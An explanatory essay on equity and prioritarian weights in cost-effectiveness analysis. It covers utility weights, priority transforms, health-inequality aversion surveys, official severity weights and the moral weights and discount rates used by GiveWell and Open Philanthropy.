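# Prioritarian and equity weights in cost-effectiveness analysis

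## Two reasons to count a benefit to a poorer person more

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares programmes by how much benefit each produces per unit of money. In its standard form, a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. An equity weight is a multiplier that makes a benefit count more or less depending on how well off the recipient is.

The case for weighting rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, because the poor person has more pressing uses for it. The second is that a unit of well-being may itself matter more when the person who gets it is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, as utilitarians do.

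Economists have discussed such weights since the 1950s, mostly for benefit-cost analysis, which prices every benefit in money. Adler (2013) reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* that the World Bank used them for a time and that the British Treasury recommends them. Hammitt (2026) notes in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that in 2025 the US government revoked its 2023 guidance on weighting and returned to its 2003 rules, which do not endorse it. Health economists weight years of healthy life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) count an extra dollar of income as worth more to a poorer person.

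### What an unweighted calculation leaves out

In health, the usual unit of benefit is the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* (Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim, 2014) calculates QALYs in the standard way, by multiplying the number of years by a quality factor on which 0 is death and 1 is full health. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so a good programme gains QALYs or averts DALYs.

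Suppose two programmes cost $100,000 each. One brings 100 QALYs to people who would have lived in good health to 70 without it. The other brings 80 QALYs to children who would otherwise have died at 10. The first programme ranks higher because it costs $1,000 per QALY, while the children's programme costs $1,250. This calculation leaves out how long the recipients would have lived without the programmes. An analyst who gave the children's QALYs any weight above 1.25 would reverse the ranking. Ottersen and colleagues report that critics have attacked the pure pursuit of QALYs for ignoring the plight of the worse off in this way.

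Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, imagine a policy that is worth $100 to a corporate attorney and costs a custodial worker $90. Its unweighted net benefit is $10. But $90 probably means a good deal more to the worker than $100 means to the attorney, and if so, the policy lowers their combined well-being. Acland and Greenberg call the multiplier that corrects for this a "utility weight". They reserve "equity weight" for any further multiplier that expresses special concern for the well-being of the poor.

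### From dollars to well-being

A utility weight needs a function that turns money into well-being. The usual choice is the isoelastic function:

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. "Isoelastic" means that, at any income level, a 1 per cent rise in income lowers the value of the next dollar by about η per cent. The slope of the function at c is the well-being gained from one more dollar, which equals c^(−η). With η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody. With η = 1, the case of log-income utility, a dollar is worth 1/c, and doubling anyone's income adds the same amount of well-being.

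Under log-income utility, where η is 1, an extra dollar is worth 1/500 to a person who consumes $500 a year and 1/5,000 to a person who consumes $5,000, a ratio of 10. The ratio rises quickly with η. Acland and Greenberg pooled 1,727 estimates of η from 158 studies and found a mean of 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.04. At 1.61, the ratio for the same two people is about 41.

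The analyst picks a reference income, gives it a weight of 1, and sets the weights for other incomes relative to it. Acland and Greenberg use the median American household income, which was $78,400 in 2021. With η at 1.61, a dollar gets a weight of 2.51 at the 25th percentile of household income and 0.22 at the 90th. If the custodial worker is at the 25th percentile and the attorney is at the 90th, the policy's apparent gain of $10 becomes a loss of about $204, measured in dollars to a median household.

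Acland and Greenberg regard the choice of utility weights as a technical matter that economists can settle by observing people's preferences. Hammitt disagrees, because choices reveal how a person ranks options but not how much better one option is than another. If u describes someone's choices, so does any increasing function f(u). Its slope is f′(u) × u′, which can't be determined from choices because f is unknown. Economists often try to solve this problem by studying attitudes to risk. Hammitt replies that the problem remains, because a person who picks the gamble with the highest expected utility also maximises every increasing function of expected utility. Adler and the philosopher John Broome solve it with an extra assumption, the Bernoulli axiom, under which people are neutral towards risk in well-being itself.

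Hammitt's point seems logically right, and it means that η rests partly on judgement. The judgement is still about how much a dollar improves a life, not how much the improvement should count. Hammitt's paper also shows that the two can get mixed when η is inferred from income-tax schedules, as some economists do, assuming that governments set rates to maximise social welfare. If a government already gives priority to the worse off, its tax rates also reflect that priority, so an analyst who takes η from those rates and then adds a weight for priority will count the priority twice.

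### From well-being to social value

Utilitarians need only the utility weights. They want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they would send a dollar where it does the most good, which will usually be to a poor person. They count equal gains in well-being equally, whoever receives them, whereas prioritarians also consider how well off the recipient is. Parfit (1995) wrote in *Equality or Priority?*, the text of a 1991 lecture that brought the view to wide attention, that "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, he wrote, utility has diminishing marginal moral importance.

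Parfit's test case comes from Thomas Nagel, who imagined a parent of two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. In Parfit's figures, moving to the suburb leaves the healthy child at a well-being of 25 and the other at 9, while moving to the city leaves them at 20 and 10. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is larger, 34 against 30. The figures already measure well-being, so anyone who favours the city needs a reason other than diminishing returns to money.

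Prioritarians express theirs with a priority transform, a concave function applied to each person's well-being before summing. The commonest form has the same shape as the isoelastic function:

g(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or g(u) = ln u when γ = 1

The inequality aversion parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly the transform favours the worse off. At γ = 0, the transform gives the utilitarian sum. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches one that always favours the worst-off person, however small that person's gain and however large the losses to others. In Nagel's case, taking the figures at face value, the suburb still ranks higher at γ = 1, but the city ranks narrowly higher at γ = 2. So a prioritarian who uses a low enough γ can agree with the utilitarian about a particular choice.

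The slope of g is u^(−γ), the social value of one more unit of well-being. Multiply it by the well-being that a dollar buys and the result is the dollar's full weight:

u^(−γ) × c^(−η)

Adler calls the added factor the "marginal moral value of utility", and notes that although the formulas for γ and η match, η describes people's own interests, while γ is a moral choice. To help make that choice, Adler offers a leaky-bucket thought experiment, in which a small amount of well-being is taken from one person and given to someone worse off, but some of it is lost on the way. If the first person is K times as well off as the second, the smallest share that can arrive and still leave the transfer worthwhile is K^(−γ). At γ = 1, if one person is twice as well off as the other, up to half can be lost.

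Suppose well-being is u = ln(c/100), which is zero at $100 a year. The person on $500 then has a well-being of 1.61, and the person on $5,000 has 3.91, or 2.43 times as much. The utility weight already made a dollar to the poorer person worth 10 times a dollar to the richer one. With γ = 1, the priority transform multiplies that by 2.43, so the poorer person's dollar counts about 24 times as much.

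A reader who saw only the 24 could not tell whether it came from log-income utility with γ = 1 or from a utilitarian's η of about 1.4 with no priority at all. Acland and Greenberg reject equity weights for a related reason. They compare two policies. In the first, the well-off gain 100 units of well-being and the poor lose 25. In the second, the well-off lose 100 and the poor gain 75. With an equity weight of 2 on the poor, both policies score 50, although the first raises total well-being and widens the gap while the second lowers the total and narrows the gap. They propose that analysts apply only utility weights, then report the equity weight at which the verdict on each policy would flip, which is 4 for the first and 1.33 for the second. Elected officials could then apply their own values. A prioritarian could accept this argument in full, because it is about who should choose the weight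 and how to report it.

### Priority and equality

Giving priority to the worse off is different from caring about equality, though the two often lead to the same recommendations. Parfit explained the difference by analogy with people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives extra weight to a benefit to a badly off person because that person is badly off in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off.

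The two views disagree about cases where the better off lose and nobody gains. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that such a loss makes things better in one respect, even if worse overall. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because, on their view, the loss doesn't make things better in any respect.

In practice, an analyst can therefore leave unaffected people out of the calculation. Weights based on rank would not allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives an example in which the worst-off of three people gets a weight of 3, the next 2 and the best-off 1. A change raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick stays at 70. The weighted total rises from 390 to 392. If Rick stays at 10 instead, the total falls from 230 to 228. A priority transform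 cannot produce this reversal, because each person's contribution depends only on their own well-being.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking can also be expressed as a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian could therefore use the same weights as a prioritarian but justify them differently.

### Where well-being reaches zero

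The figure of 24 depends on setting the zero of well-being at $100, a choice made so far without justification. If the zero is set at $250 instead, so that u = ln(c/250), the poorer person's dollar counts about 43 times as much as the richer person's.

| Consumption at which well-being is zero | Well-being at $500 | Well-being at $5,000 | Relative value of the poorer person's dollar, utility weight only | The same with γ = 1 |
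|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6.21 | 8.52 | 10 | 14 |
| $100 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 10 | 24 |
| $250 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 10 | 43 |
| $450 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 10 | 229 |

The utility weight stays at 10 wherever the zero of well-being is set. Moving the zero subtracts the same amount from both people's well-being, so it doesn't change the slope of the curve, which is all a utilitarian needs. The priority transform depends on the ratio between the two levels, which is meaningful only once the zero is fixed. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

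Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, describe the zero as a point of absolute priority. As a person's well-being falls towards it, the weight on that person's gains grows without limit for any γ above 0. Below zero, the transform either is undefined or no longer favours the worse off. They therefore suggest setting zero at or below the subsistence level, the least a person can live on, though they add that this is open to moral debate. Adler had earlier proposed setting it at a life only just worth living, by analogy with the QALY scale, where zero is a state no better than death. The two standards may imply different incomes, and for people as poor as the one on $500, a modest difference between them could change the weight severalfold.

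The choice of zero point for well-being matters less when η is high. In Adler's example, the incomes are $20,000 and $100,000, and well-being is zero at a subsistence level of $1,000. Adding priority with γ = 1 raises the poorer person's relative weight from 5 to 7.7 if η is 1, but only from 24.9 to 26.1 if η is 2. With a higher η, well-being rises less at high incomes, so the richer person is not as far ahead in well-being and priority adds less to the poorer person's weight. Even when η is 2, though, raising the subsistence level to $5,000 increases the weight from 26.1 to 31.7.

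An analyst can also choose a zero by accident. Acland and Greenberg write the isoelastic function with an extra −1 in the numerator, which doesn't change the slope, and so doesn't change the utility weights, but sets utility to zero at an income of exactly 1. This is harmless in their analysis because they use only utility weights. But an analyst who applied a priority transform to the same function would set the zero at $1 a year, or at $1,000 if income were recorded in thousands. In the second case, the formula would give no answer for the person on $500.

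## How health economists set weights for the worse off

Health economists usually apply the priority transform to health rather than to well-being as a whole. Some of their weights favour socially disadvantaged groups, whose members tend to live shorter and sicker lives. Others are based only on the patient's health, measured by how severe the illness is now, how much more health it will take away, or how much health the patient will have had over a lifetime.

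### Gains and losses across social groups

Researchers at the University of York developed distributional cost-effectiveness analysis. The analyst first divides the population into groups, often fifths ranked by income or by the deprivation of their neighbourhoods, then estimates how many QALYs each group gains from a programme and how many it loses because the money is no longer available for other care. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017) warn in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* that a programme that seems to favour the poor may do nothing for them, or even harm them, if the money comes from services they rely on more than others do.

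*Comparing health inequality impact magnitudes across disease interventions* (Cookson, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary treatment for sickle cell disease in England to show how health gains and losses are counted. The treatment gives 500 patients one QALY each, at £40,000 per patient. The health service could buy a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, so funding the treatment means giving up about 667 QALYs, and the treatment fails a conventional cost-effectiveness test. But sickle cell disease is most common in deprived areas. If every fifth of the population bears an equal share of the losses, the two most deprived fifths together gain a net 81 QALYs, while the other three lose a net 246.

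To weigh one against the other, analysts usually choose the Atkinson function, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. It is the priority transform with ε in place of γ and lifetime health, h, in place of well-being. Lifetime health is usually the number of QALYs that a newborn in the group can expect. One more QALY at that level is worth h^(−ε), and dividing this value for the poorer group by the value for the richer group gives the weight:

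h_poor^(−ε) / h_rich^(−ε) = (h_rich/h_poor)^ε

*Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) estimates ε at 5.36 for the Dutch public. It uses 62 healthy years for the poorest fifth and 74 for the richest, so a QALY for the poorest fifth would have (74/62)^5.36, or 2.58, times the weight of a QALY for the richest. An earlier survey, *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016), estimates ε at 10.95. The table applies both values to the sickle cell treatment, using estimates of lifetime health in England from *A Method for Comparing Health Inequality Impact Magnitudes* (Cookson, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the sickle cell paper.

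| Neighbourhood deprivation | Lifetime QALYs per person | Net QALYs from the treatment | Weight at ε = 5.36 | Weight at ε = 10.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 62.2 | +47 | 2.41 | 6.04 |
| Second | 65.5 | +34 | 1.83 | 3.43 |
| Middle | 69.5 | −46 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| Fourth | 71.1 | −92 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Least deprived fifth | 73.3 | −108 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | −165 | −102 | +82 |

The treatment fails at the Dutch value of ε and passes at the English one, and the result changes at an ε of about 9. The result also depends on who bears the losses. In another scenario from the sickle cell paper, the most deprived fifth bears 24 per cent of the losses and the least deprived fifth bears 16 per cent. With that split, the total is about −84 even at ε = 10.95.

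The options are closer in a real example, bowel cancer screening in England. The health service could spend a fixed budget on reminding everyone to attend screening, or on reminding only people in the poorest areas. Robson and colleagues report that the universal reminder gains 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people and the targeted one 3,850. The targeted reminder ranks higher when ε is above 8.

The Atkinson weight depends on the ratio between two groups' health, while the Kolm weight, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, depends on the gap in years. The Kolm weight is e^(α(h_rich − h_poor)), where a higher α means stronger aversion to inequality. If everyone gains ten healthy years, so that the groups stand at 72 and 84, the Atkinson weight at ε = 10.95 falls from 6.9 to 5.4 because the ratio has shrunk, but the Kolm weight stays the same because the gap is still 12 years. Asaria,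 Griffin and Cookson (2016), in the tutorial *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, treat the choice between relative and absolute measures as a value judgement and suggest calculating several measures if no choice is clear.

### Asking the public how much equality is worth

The Dutch and English values of ε come from the same exercise. In the English version, respondents first learned the gap in healthy years between the richest and poorest fifths, then chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always added 7 healthy years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Programme B always added 3 for the richest, but its gain for the poorest started at 8 and fell by one year with each question, down to 2. The question at which someone switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up to help the poorest. The researchers then solve for the ε that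 makes the two programmes equally good at that point.

Of the 244 people who gave usable answers, about 82 per cent were willing to give up some total health, and only 3 per cent wanted the largest total. The median respondent switched when B's gain for the poorest fell from 4 years to 3, which implies ε = 10.95 and a weight of 6.95. The median Dutch respondent switched one question earlier, when that gain fell from 5 years to 4, and this one-year difference in a hypothetical question reduces the weight to 2.6.

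Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, gave a similar questionnaire to 965 Americans, 440 of whom answered consistently. The median ε was 9.1, which implies a weight of 7.2. The median American switched at the same question as the median English respondent, but the two values of ε differ because the researchers assumed a wider gap in health in the American study, 58 years against 72. They had to guess those figures because nobody had yet estimated them by income.

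The American median also comes from a sharply divided sample. Of the 440 respondents, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, so 65 per cent never switched. Those who always chose B preferred it even when it gave both groups fewer years than A. No value of ε can represent that preference, since a prioritarian would not make everyone worse off. Some of these people may be egalitarians of the kind Parfit's Levelling Down Objection targets. Others were probably answering without much thought, since the median weight was only 2.6 among the 104 respondents who spent at least 15 minutes on the questionnaire, not counting an introductory video.

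The Dutch survey, which tested whether respondents understood the task, supports that suspicion. Among those who did badly on the tests and gave answers that fitted any category, 20 per cent chose B every time and 18 per cent chose A every time. Among those who did best, the figures were 5 and 1 per cent. But screening left 472 of the 1,101 respondents, and those removed tended to be older, poorer and less educated. Robson and colleagues reweighted the remainder by age, sex and education, but they accept that this can't correct for unobserved differences.

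Medians from other countries run from 3.52 in Norway to 27.16 in Australia. For groups at 62 and 74 healthy years, the Norwegian median implies a weight of 1.9 for the worse-off group, and the Australian median implies a weight of about 120. Some of the spread may reflect national values, but the surveys also differed in wording, group labels and how strictly they screened answers.

The Dutch team asked every question twice, first about two unnamed groups and then about the richest and poorest fifths. The median ε was the same both times. About 52 per cent of respondents gave the same answer in both versions, while 31 per cent gave up more health when the worse-off group was poor and 18 per cent gave up less. So roughly half were responding to poor health itself, regardless of income. However, the order was fixed, and some people may just have repeated their first answers.

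### Turning ε into a weight

The weight depends on how health is measured as well as on ε. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, calculated three measures for the same English population. Lifetime QALYs range from 66.4 in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods to 77.6 in the least deprived, and years in good health range from 51.4 to 70.0. At ε = 10, the weight is 4.79 using lifetime QALYs and 21.69 using years in good health.

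The second weight is larger because counting only years in good health scores every other year as zero, as if it were no better than death. People in deprived areas spend more years in poor health, so this exaggerates how far behind they are. Skarda and colleagues suggest scoring a year in good health at 0.95 and any other year at 0.6, based on survey answers about quality of life. With that correction, the weight falls back to about 4.8. An analyst should therefore use ε only with the kind of health measure described in the survey used to estimate it.

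Cookson and colleagues simulated hypothetical treatments for 1,336 diseases in England, which gives some indication of how often such weights would change a decision. They estimated how much each treatment would narrow the gap in total QALYs between the most and least deprived fifths, as a percentage of the QALYs lost elsewhere by funding it. For the sickle cell treatment this figure is 26 per cent. Across all the diseases it ranged from 45 per cent, for disorders caused by opioid use, to −33 per cent, for a type of skin damage from ultraviolet light that is more common in richer areas. It was at least 5 per cent for 42 per cent of diseases, but at least 20 per cent for only 1.6 per cent.

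These figures assume that each treatment gains as many QALYs as it displaces, and that patients from rich and poor areas are equally likely to get it and benefit equally. If richer patients take up new treatments faster, more of those treatments will widen the gap. With that caveat, most new treatments seem to change inequality too little for a weight to matter much, except where cost-effectiveness is borderline.

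### Weights that follow the illness

The other family of weights needs a definition of how badly off a patient is, and different definitions can rank patients differently. Lindemark, Norheim and Johansson (2014), in *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs*, compared two definitions across eight conditions. A deaf child without a cochlear implant can expect 38.5 QALYs over a lifetime, while a stroke patient aged 70 can expect 76.4, so the child is far worse off by lifetime health. Proportional shortfall, the share of a patient's remaining QALYs that the illness removes, ranks the stroke patient as slightly worse off, at 0.60 against 0.58. The stroke removes about 10 of the patient's remaining 16 QALYs, and deafness removes about 42 of the child's 73. Absolute shortfall, the number of remaining QALYs that the illness removes, would again rank the child as worse off. Lindemark and colleagues prefer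 lifetime health because proportional shortfall ignores how much health people have already had.

Ottersen and colleagues questioned 96 medical and dental students in Norway to estimate weights for lifetime priority. The students imagined a society of five groups of equal size, expecting 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 lifetime QALYs. One programme would give 10 more QALYs to each person in the best-off group. For each of the other groups, the students stated what gain per person would be equally important. A student who answered 4 QALYs for the group expecting 25 gave each QALY in that group a weight of 10/4, or 2.5. The median weight was 2.5 for that group and 3.3 for the group expecting 10.

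These weights rise much more slowly than the surveys of social groups would predict. An Atkinson function needs an ε of about 0.6 to produce the weight of 3.3, and about 0.9 to produce the 2.5. The students were few and unrepresentative, but that probably doesn't explain a roughly tenfold difference in ε. A likelier reason is that people choose a moderate weight for two groups who are 12 years apart, and the formula turns that weight into a very high ε because 74 is not much larger than 62. If so, it would be a mistake to use that ε for patients whose lifetime health differs by a factor of two or seven.

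The students disagreed most about the worst off. When they ranked the groups directly, only 47 per cent put the group at 10 above the group at 25. Ottersen and colleagues suspect this is because the students were reluctant to favour the very young. They describe an infant and a 25-year-old who are both terminally ill and would each gain 5 QALYs from treatment. Many people would not intuitively favour the infant, as priority by lifetime health requires.

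### Lifetime health near zero

Suppose a programme can save either a 5-year-old or a 40-year-old, and either would then live to 70 in good health. The child gains 65 years and the adult 30, a ratio of 2.2. Under a log transform, where ε is 1, a year has a weight of 1/h. Gains this large pass through many levels of health, so a single weight will not do. Haaland, Lindemark and Johansson (2019), in *A flexible formula for incorporating distributive concerns into cost-effectiveness analyses*, integrate the weight over the whole range that the patient gains. For the log transform, this gives:

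(ln 70 − ln 5) / (ln 70 − ln 40) = 2.64/0.56 = 4.7

The ratio is 7.6 if the child would have died at 1 instead of 5, and about 18 for a baby who would have died after a day. The weighted ratio grows without limit as the age at death approaches zero, whereas the unweighted ratio never exceeds 2.3. The growth is much faster when ε is above 1. At ε = 2, saving the 5-year-old counts as much as saving 17 people aged 40, and at the Dutch value of 5.36, as much as saving nearly 9,500. When ε is below 1, the ratio has a ceiling, which is 4.1 at ε = 0.5.

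With income, the weight on a gain becomes extremely large only for people close to the chosen zero of well-being, but with lifetime health the problem arises for every newborn. Haaland and colleagues' formula avoids this by letting the analyst set the weight to 1 at a reference level such as 70 QALYs, fix a maximum, and decide whether the weight peaks at zero or somewhat above it. Even a crude cap that stopped the log weight from rising below 10 years would lower the ratio to 4.4 for the 5-year-old and keep it from ever passing 5.3. The cap is a moral choice too, and the disagreement among Ottersen's students suggests that it would be contested.

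### What official bodies do

Official weights have mostly been based on severity of illness, and they are small compared with the survey results. In 2022 NICE, England's health appraisal body, adopted rules that give a QALY a weight of 1.2 if patients stand to lose at least 12 QALYs or 85 per cent of their remaining health, and 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 18 QALYs or 95 per cent. The Netherlands uses proportional shortfall to set the most it will normally pay for a QALY. Its 2015 reference values range from €20,000 for the mildest conditions to €80,000 for the most severe, equivalent to a weight of up to 4. In Norway, a government committee proposed three classes of severity with different cost limits in 2014, and the government chose absolute shortfall as its measure of severity in 2016.

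NICE announced in 2025 that it would start using distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, but Skarda and colleagues note that it would do so only to measure effects on social inequality, not to value them. Its committees can consider evidence of a substantial effect on inequality alongside cost-effectiveness, but its guidance discourages companies from using equity weights to combine the two.

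This is close to what Wailoo, Tsuchiya and McCabe (2009) argued in *Weighting must wait*, that analysts were not yet ready to build equity weights into cost-effectiveness analysis. Much of what was missing then is now available. Analysts can estimate which groups lose as well as which gain, and several countries have their own estimates of ε. *The Inequality-Adjusted Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio* (2026) sets out how to apply equity weights to the usual cost per QALY or, equivalently, to the cost limit that a treatment must meet.

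The estimates of ε remain the weak point. Boujaoude, Devlin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods behind them and concluded that they need substantial improvement before the results can routinely inform decisions. Decision-makers can still use the weights in the meantime if they use them to test a conclusion rather than to determine it. Cookson and colleagues recommended in 2017 that analysts try a range of weights and let decision-makers discuss the results. *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* (2026) also reports the ε at which the ranking changes, much as Acland and Greenberg proposed for income. For the screening reminders, that value is 8, and a committee can ask whether it cares about inequality that much.

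## Log income and steeper curves at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes, so both have to decide how much good an extra dollar does. Both use log-income utility, where η is 1. Critics have argued that η should be higher, and GiveWell itself uses a higher value when it discounts future income.

### GiveWell's unit

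GiveWell's moral weights are the relative values it gives to outcomes such as a death averted. GiveWell (2025) gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3. A doubling counts as 1 whatever the starting income, which is right only if utility is logarithmic in income. A 10 per cent rise in consumption for a year is then worth log₂(1.1), or about 0.14, so averting a five-year-old's death is worth as much as giving about 975 people that rise.

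In early 2019 the weights came mainly from the personal values of GiveWell's staff, who put a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents valued saving lives more relative to income than the staff did, and valued young children's lives much more than adults'. GiveWell moved both figures to 100, then adjusted them by age using answers from about 70 large donors. GiveWell calls the resulting weights unsatisfactory because they grew out of ad hoc projects and have no clear rationale.

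A second round of surveys did little to resolve the question. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes 2025 pilots in Kenya and India that tested several ways of making hypothetical answers more realistic. The Kenyan results were close to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents said they would not give up saving one more child for any number of extra cash transfers. Taken literally, that answer puts an infinite value on a life, so any average depends on how the analyst treats these responses.

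### Open Philanthropy's unit and its bar

Open Philanthropy measures benefits against a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, roughly US income per person when it adopted the framework. A grant that does that much good per dollar scores 1x. Under log-income utility, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year scores 100x.

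This is how Open Philanthropy set its first bar, the minimum score for a grant. Its *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* compares average American income, about $34,000, with the $290 a year of people who received cash from the charity GiveDirectly. For a year, $34,000 could double the income of one American or, after overheads of about 10 per cent, of about 106 recipients. Cash to the very poor therefore scored roughly 100x, and Open Philanthropy looked for grants that did better.

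Open Philanthropy at first valued averting one DALY at $50,000, the same as raising the incomes of 100 people by 1 per cent. It later doubled the figure to $100,000, partly because respondents to IDinsight's 2019 survey valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. The new value equals 2 units of natural-log income, or 2.9 doublings of income, while GiveWell's is 2.3 doublings. That is why Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports a weight on health, relative to income, 25 per cent higher than GiveWell's.

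The bar rose to about 1,000x in 2019 and about 2,100x in 2023, and stood at about 2,000x in December 2025. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a cut to about 1,000x. A dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, which for a health programme means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving made the cut mainly because it expects more money to be available in future, and had not changed its view of what income is worth to the poor. It puts the new bar at about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, which was originally the value of cash transfers. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts GiveWell's own threshold at 6 times the benchmark, down from 8 earlier in the year.

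Neither organisation applies a priority transform, so the 100x for cash is purely a utility weight. In GiveWell's 2026 podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, Adam Salisbury, who leads its work on incomes, says he is particularly concerned about people near subsistence, but his reason is that another dollar a day can determine whether they have enough to eat. Log-income utility already captures some of this, since an extra dollar a day is worth 0.74 doublings to someone on $1.50 a day and 0.42 to someone on $3.

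### One curve between countries, another over time

GiveWell discounts future gains in income by 4 per cent a year. This rate has three components (GiveWell 2020): 1.4 per cent for the risk that the benefits never arrive, 0.9 per cent for benefits such as better nutrition that compound over time, and 1.7 per cent because recipients will be richer in future. The 1.7 per cent is based on consumption growth of 3 per cent a year and an η of 1.59.

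To see where it comes from, start with a small percentage rise in consumption, such as 1 per cent. It brings a number of dollars proportional to c, and each dollar is worth c^(−η), so its value is proportional to:

c × c^(−η) = c^(1−η)

When η is 1, the exponent is zero and a given percentage rise is worth the same at any income. When η is 1.59, its value is proportional to c^(−0.59). After a year of 3 per cent growth, the same percentage rise is therefore worth about 1.7 per cent less, since 1.03^(−0.59) is 0.983.

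GiveWell therefore uses η = 1 to compare people in different places and η = 1.59 to compare the same people at different times. According to *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, a 2023 report by Kudymowa and Hu that GiveWell commissioned, GiveWell chose this deliberately because log-income utility is convenient. Using η = 1 throughout would cut the discount rate to 2.3 per cent.

GiveWell applies its 4 per cent rate to percentage gains in income. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, note that this is equivalent to a rate of more than 7 per cent on gains measured in dollars. When income grows by 3 per cent a year, a fixed dollar gain becomes a smaller share of it each year, so the two rates compound (1.04 × 1.03 = 1.071).

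Founders Pledge, which advises donors and borrows GiveWell's framework, has the same inconsistency. *We should value income doublings equally across time and place*, a post by Nico, a member of its research team, argues that the 0.9 per cent component probably also reflects diminishing returns to income. If so, richer recipients account for 2.6 of the 4 percentage points, which implies an η of 1.87. Nico is unsure because GiveWell has published little about that component, so 1.59 is the safer reading.

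The post's example is a deworming programme that works in both Madagascar (income of about $500 per head) and Côte d'Ivoire (about $2,500). After 48 years of 3 per cent growth, a person in Madagascar would have about $2,000, and the discount for being richer would reduce the value of doubling that person's income to about 30 per cent of what it is today. Yet the same model gives full value to doubling the income of someone in Côte d'Ivoire who has $2,500 now.

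Founders Pledge could make its models consistent by setting η to either 1 or 1.87 throughout. Using 1 would lower the discount rate to 1.4 per cent and almost double the programme's cost-effectiveness rating, from 12.1 to 23.2. Using 1.87 would make the recipient's country matter much more. Doubling an income in Malawi would be worth 1.9 times as much as in Ethiopia, 3.4 times as much as in Kenya and 75 times as much as in the United States.

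The effect of the first option depends on whether the 0.9 per cent component is also removed. For a steady percentage gain in income that lasts 40 years, cutting the discount rate from 4 to 2.3 per cent raises the total value by about 31 per cent, while cutting it to 1.4 per cent raises the total by about 54 per cent. The value of deworming rises more because its effects on income come later, when the children have grown up.

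Karthik Tadepalli, a GiveWell economist giving his own view, defended the mixture in a reply to Nico. He argued that an analyst could use log-income utility because it is practical, and treat the higher discount rate as a correction for the way log utility overvalues gains to richer people. This seems reasonable if the recipients of different programmes are about equally poor. It works less well for Madagascar and Côte d'Ivoire, because the correction applies only to growth, and the income gap between the two countries is larger than the gap 48 years of growth would create.

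### Estimates with a steeper curve

Tadepalli had earlier argued for a higher η himself. Open Philanthropy's model of economic growth, with some adjustments, gave faster productivity growth worldwide a score of 169x. He recalculated it with η = 1.5 and at first found a fall of about 90 per cent. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy then noticed that one of the spreadsheet's inputs was still in log units. The corrected score was 130x, a fall of 23 per cent. Tadepalli also found that if income growth were shared as unequally as it has been in the United States since 1976, the score would be 108x even under log-income utility, a larger fall than the steeper curve caused.

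The 130x isn't comparable to the usual 100x for cash, though. With η = 1.5, a dollar is worth 100^1.5, or 1,000, times as much to someone with one-hundredth the income. Berger warned that the result could depend heavily on whose income defines the unit.

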